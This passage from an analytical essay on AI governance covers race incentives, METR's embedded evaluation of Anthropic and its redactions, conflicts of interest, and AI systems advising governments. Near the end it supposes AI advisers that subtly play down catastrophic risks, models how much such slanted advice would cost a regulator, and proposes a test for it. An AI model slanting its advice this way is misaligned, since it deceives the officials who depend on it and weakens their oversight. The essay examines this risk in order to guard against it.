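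At 0.5 the same calculation gives 29%, but the threat behind it is no longer believable. A country that caught its rival cheating would get 0.5 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it would probably let the cheat win. The agreement would need another penalty, such as trade sanctions.

Amodei's September plan starts with verification. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun this step on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

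Anthropic may also have gone further and paused the release of its next frontier model. On 30 November a British MP, David Reed, asked the Foreign Office about the company's decision to do so. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), does not comment on the pause, but mentions talks among G7 foreign ministers and the prime minister's call for international agreement on four "guardrails". A leading company may be able to delay a release without losing much, so its payoff from holding back alone could be better than the 1 in the table. A company that is already behind is less able to do this.

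Shared AI advisers could reduce the risk that two governments misread each other, but accurate advice alone would not stop a race while racing benefits them more than restraint. The advisers could contribute more by helping to design inspections and penalties that change these incentives. Goldhaber expects the advisers to suggest suitable hardware and institutions for this.

Goldhaber also imagines that a large majority of the public might demand that the race stop if everyone's adviser warned of the danger and people knew that others had received the same warning. This would put political pressure on elected leaders, but much less on leaders who do not have to win elections. Trustworthy advisers would also have to arrive in time, and Goldhaber worries that they could take much longer to build than merely smarter ones.

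### Evidence that only the companies hold

A few companies hold much of the most important information about advanced AI. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see how quickly the next one is improving or how much of the research is done by AI. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to find out.

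Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

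The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

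Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its general position, explained in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety information could help malicious people, some is commercially sensitive, and outside evaluators can see it on the public's behalf. Its reason for the redactions is plausible and also convenient for the company. If rivals learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace, the race might well get faster, and Anthropic would lose an advantage.

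The arrangement gave METR some independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

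METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told the evaluators. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public statement in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but it would have reassured readers more than the private version.

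An evaluator's conclusion is most useful when experts agree on how to interpret the evidence. An auditor can check a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants have settled rules. Cotra's point about the lack of agreed methods suggests that AI risk is different, and that outside experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. METR's own account supports this, since its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings.

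Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment on 27 November. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would answer most of Anthropic's stated objection, provided the committee could prevent leaks.

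The British government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute, also depends on developers' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Brendan Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing. In December the government said that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before release.

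Commercial interests also make the companies' warnings hard to interpret. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A claim that its AI is improving dangerously fast may impress investors, and an industry-wide slowdown could preserve its lead. The warning may still be sincere and correct. But officials usually have good reason to believe a warning that hurts whoever gives it, and they cannot assume that this one does, so they need to see the evidence for themselves.

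### Advice from companies with a stake in the answer

The companies that hold this evidence also make the systems governments consult. British civil servants have tried Microsoft's Copilot, and in 2025 the government's own set of AI tools, Humphrey, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official who asks such a tool how strictly to regulate AI is consulting the product of a company the rules would affect. Goldhaber worries that developers have a strong incentive to make their AI advisers subtly play down catastrophic risks, but gives no example of this happening.

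Human advisers can have similar conflicts. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's former AI adviser, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. Officials can ask a person about outside jobs and exclude them from particular meetings, but they cannot remove a company's influence from a model it trained.

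Optimists expect competition to help. Amodei thinks companies can compete on safety as well as speed. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers could put similar pressure on a company whose adviser gave slanted advice, if they could detect the slant.

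A government could also ask several advisers. In the earlier example, a 90% accurate adviser was worth 47 to the regulator, or 23.5 if it played down half of its warnings. Suppose three advisers, each from a different company, find the same warnings, but each independently plays down a random half of them. The regulator would then hear 87.5% of the warnings from at least one adviser, and the three together would be worth about 41. If all three played down the same half, they would be worth no more than one. Companies that compete on most things may still share an interest in light regulation, so they would be most likely to play down the same warnings when those warnings are about AI itself.

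The Danish experiments gave councillors similar figures with and without the labels "public" and "private". A government could use a similar method to test for bias in how an AI adviser reads evidence. It could give the adviser the same accident figures twice, once as data about a chemical plant and once as data about an AI developer, and compare the recommendations. This test would not reveal gaps in the evidence that the companies have chosen to release.
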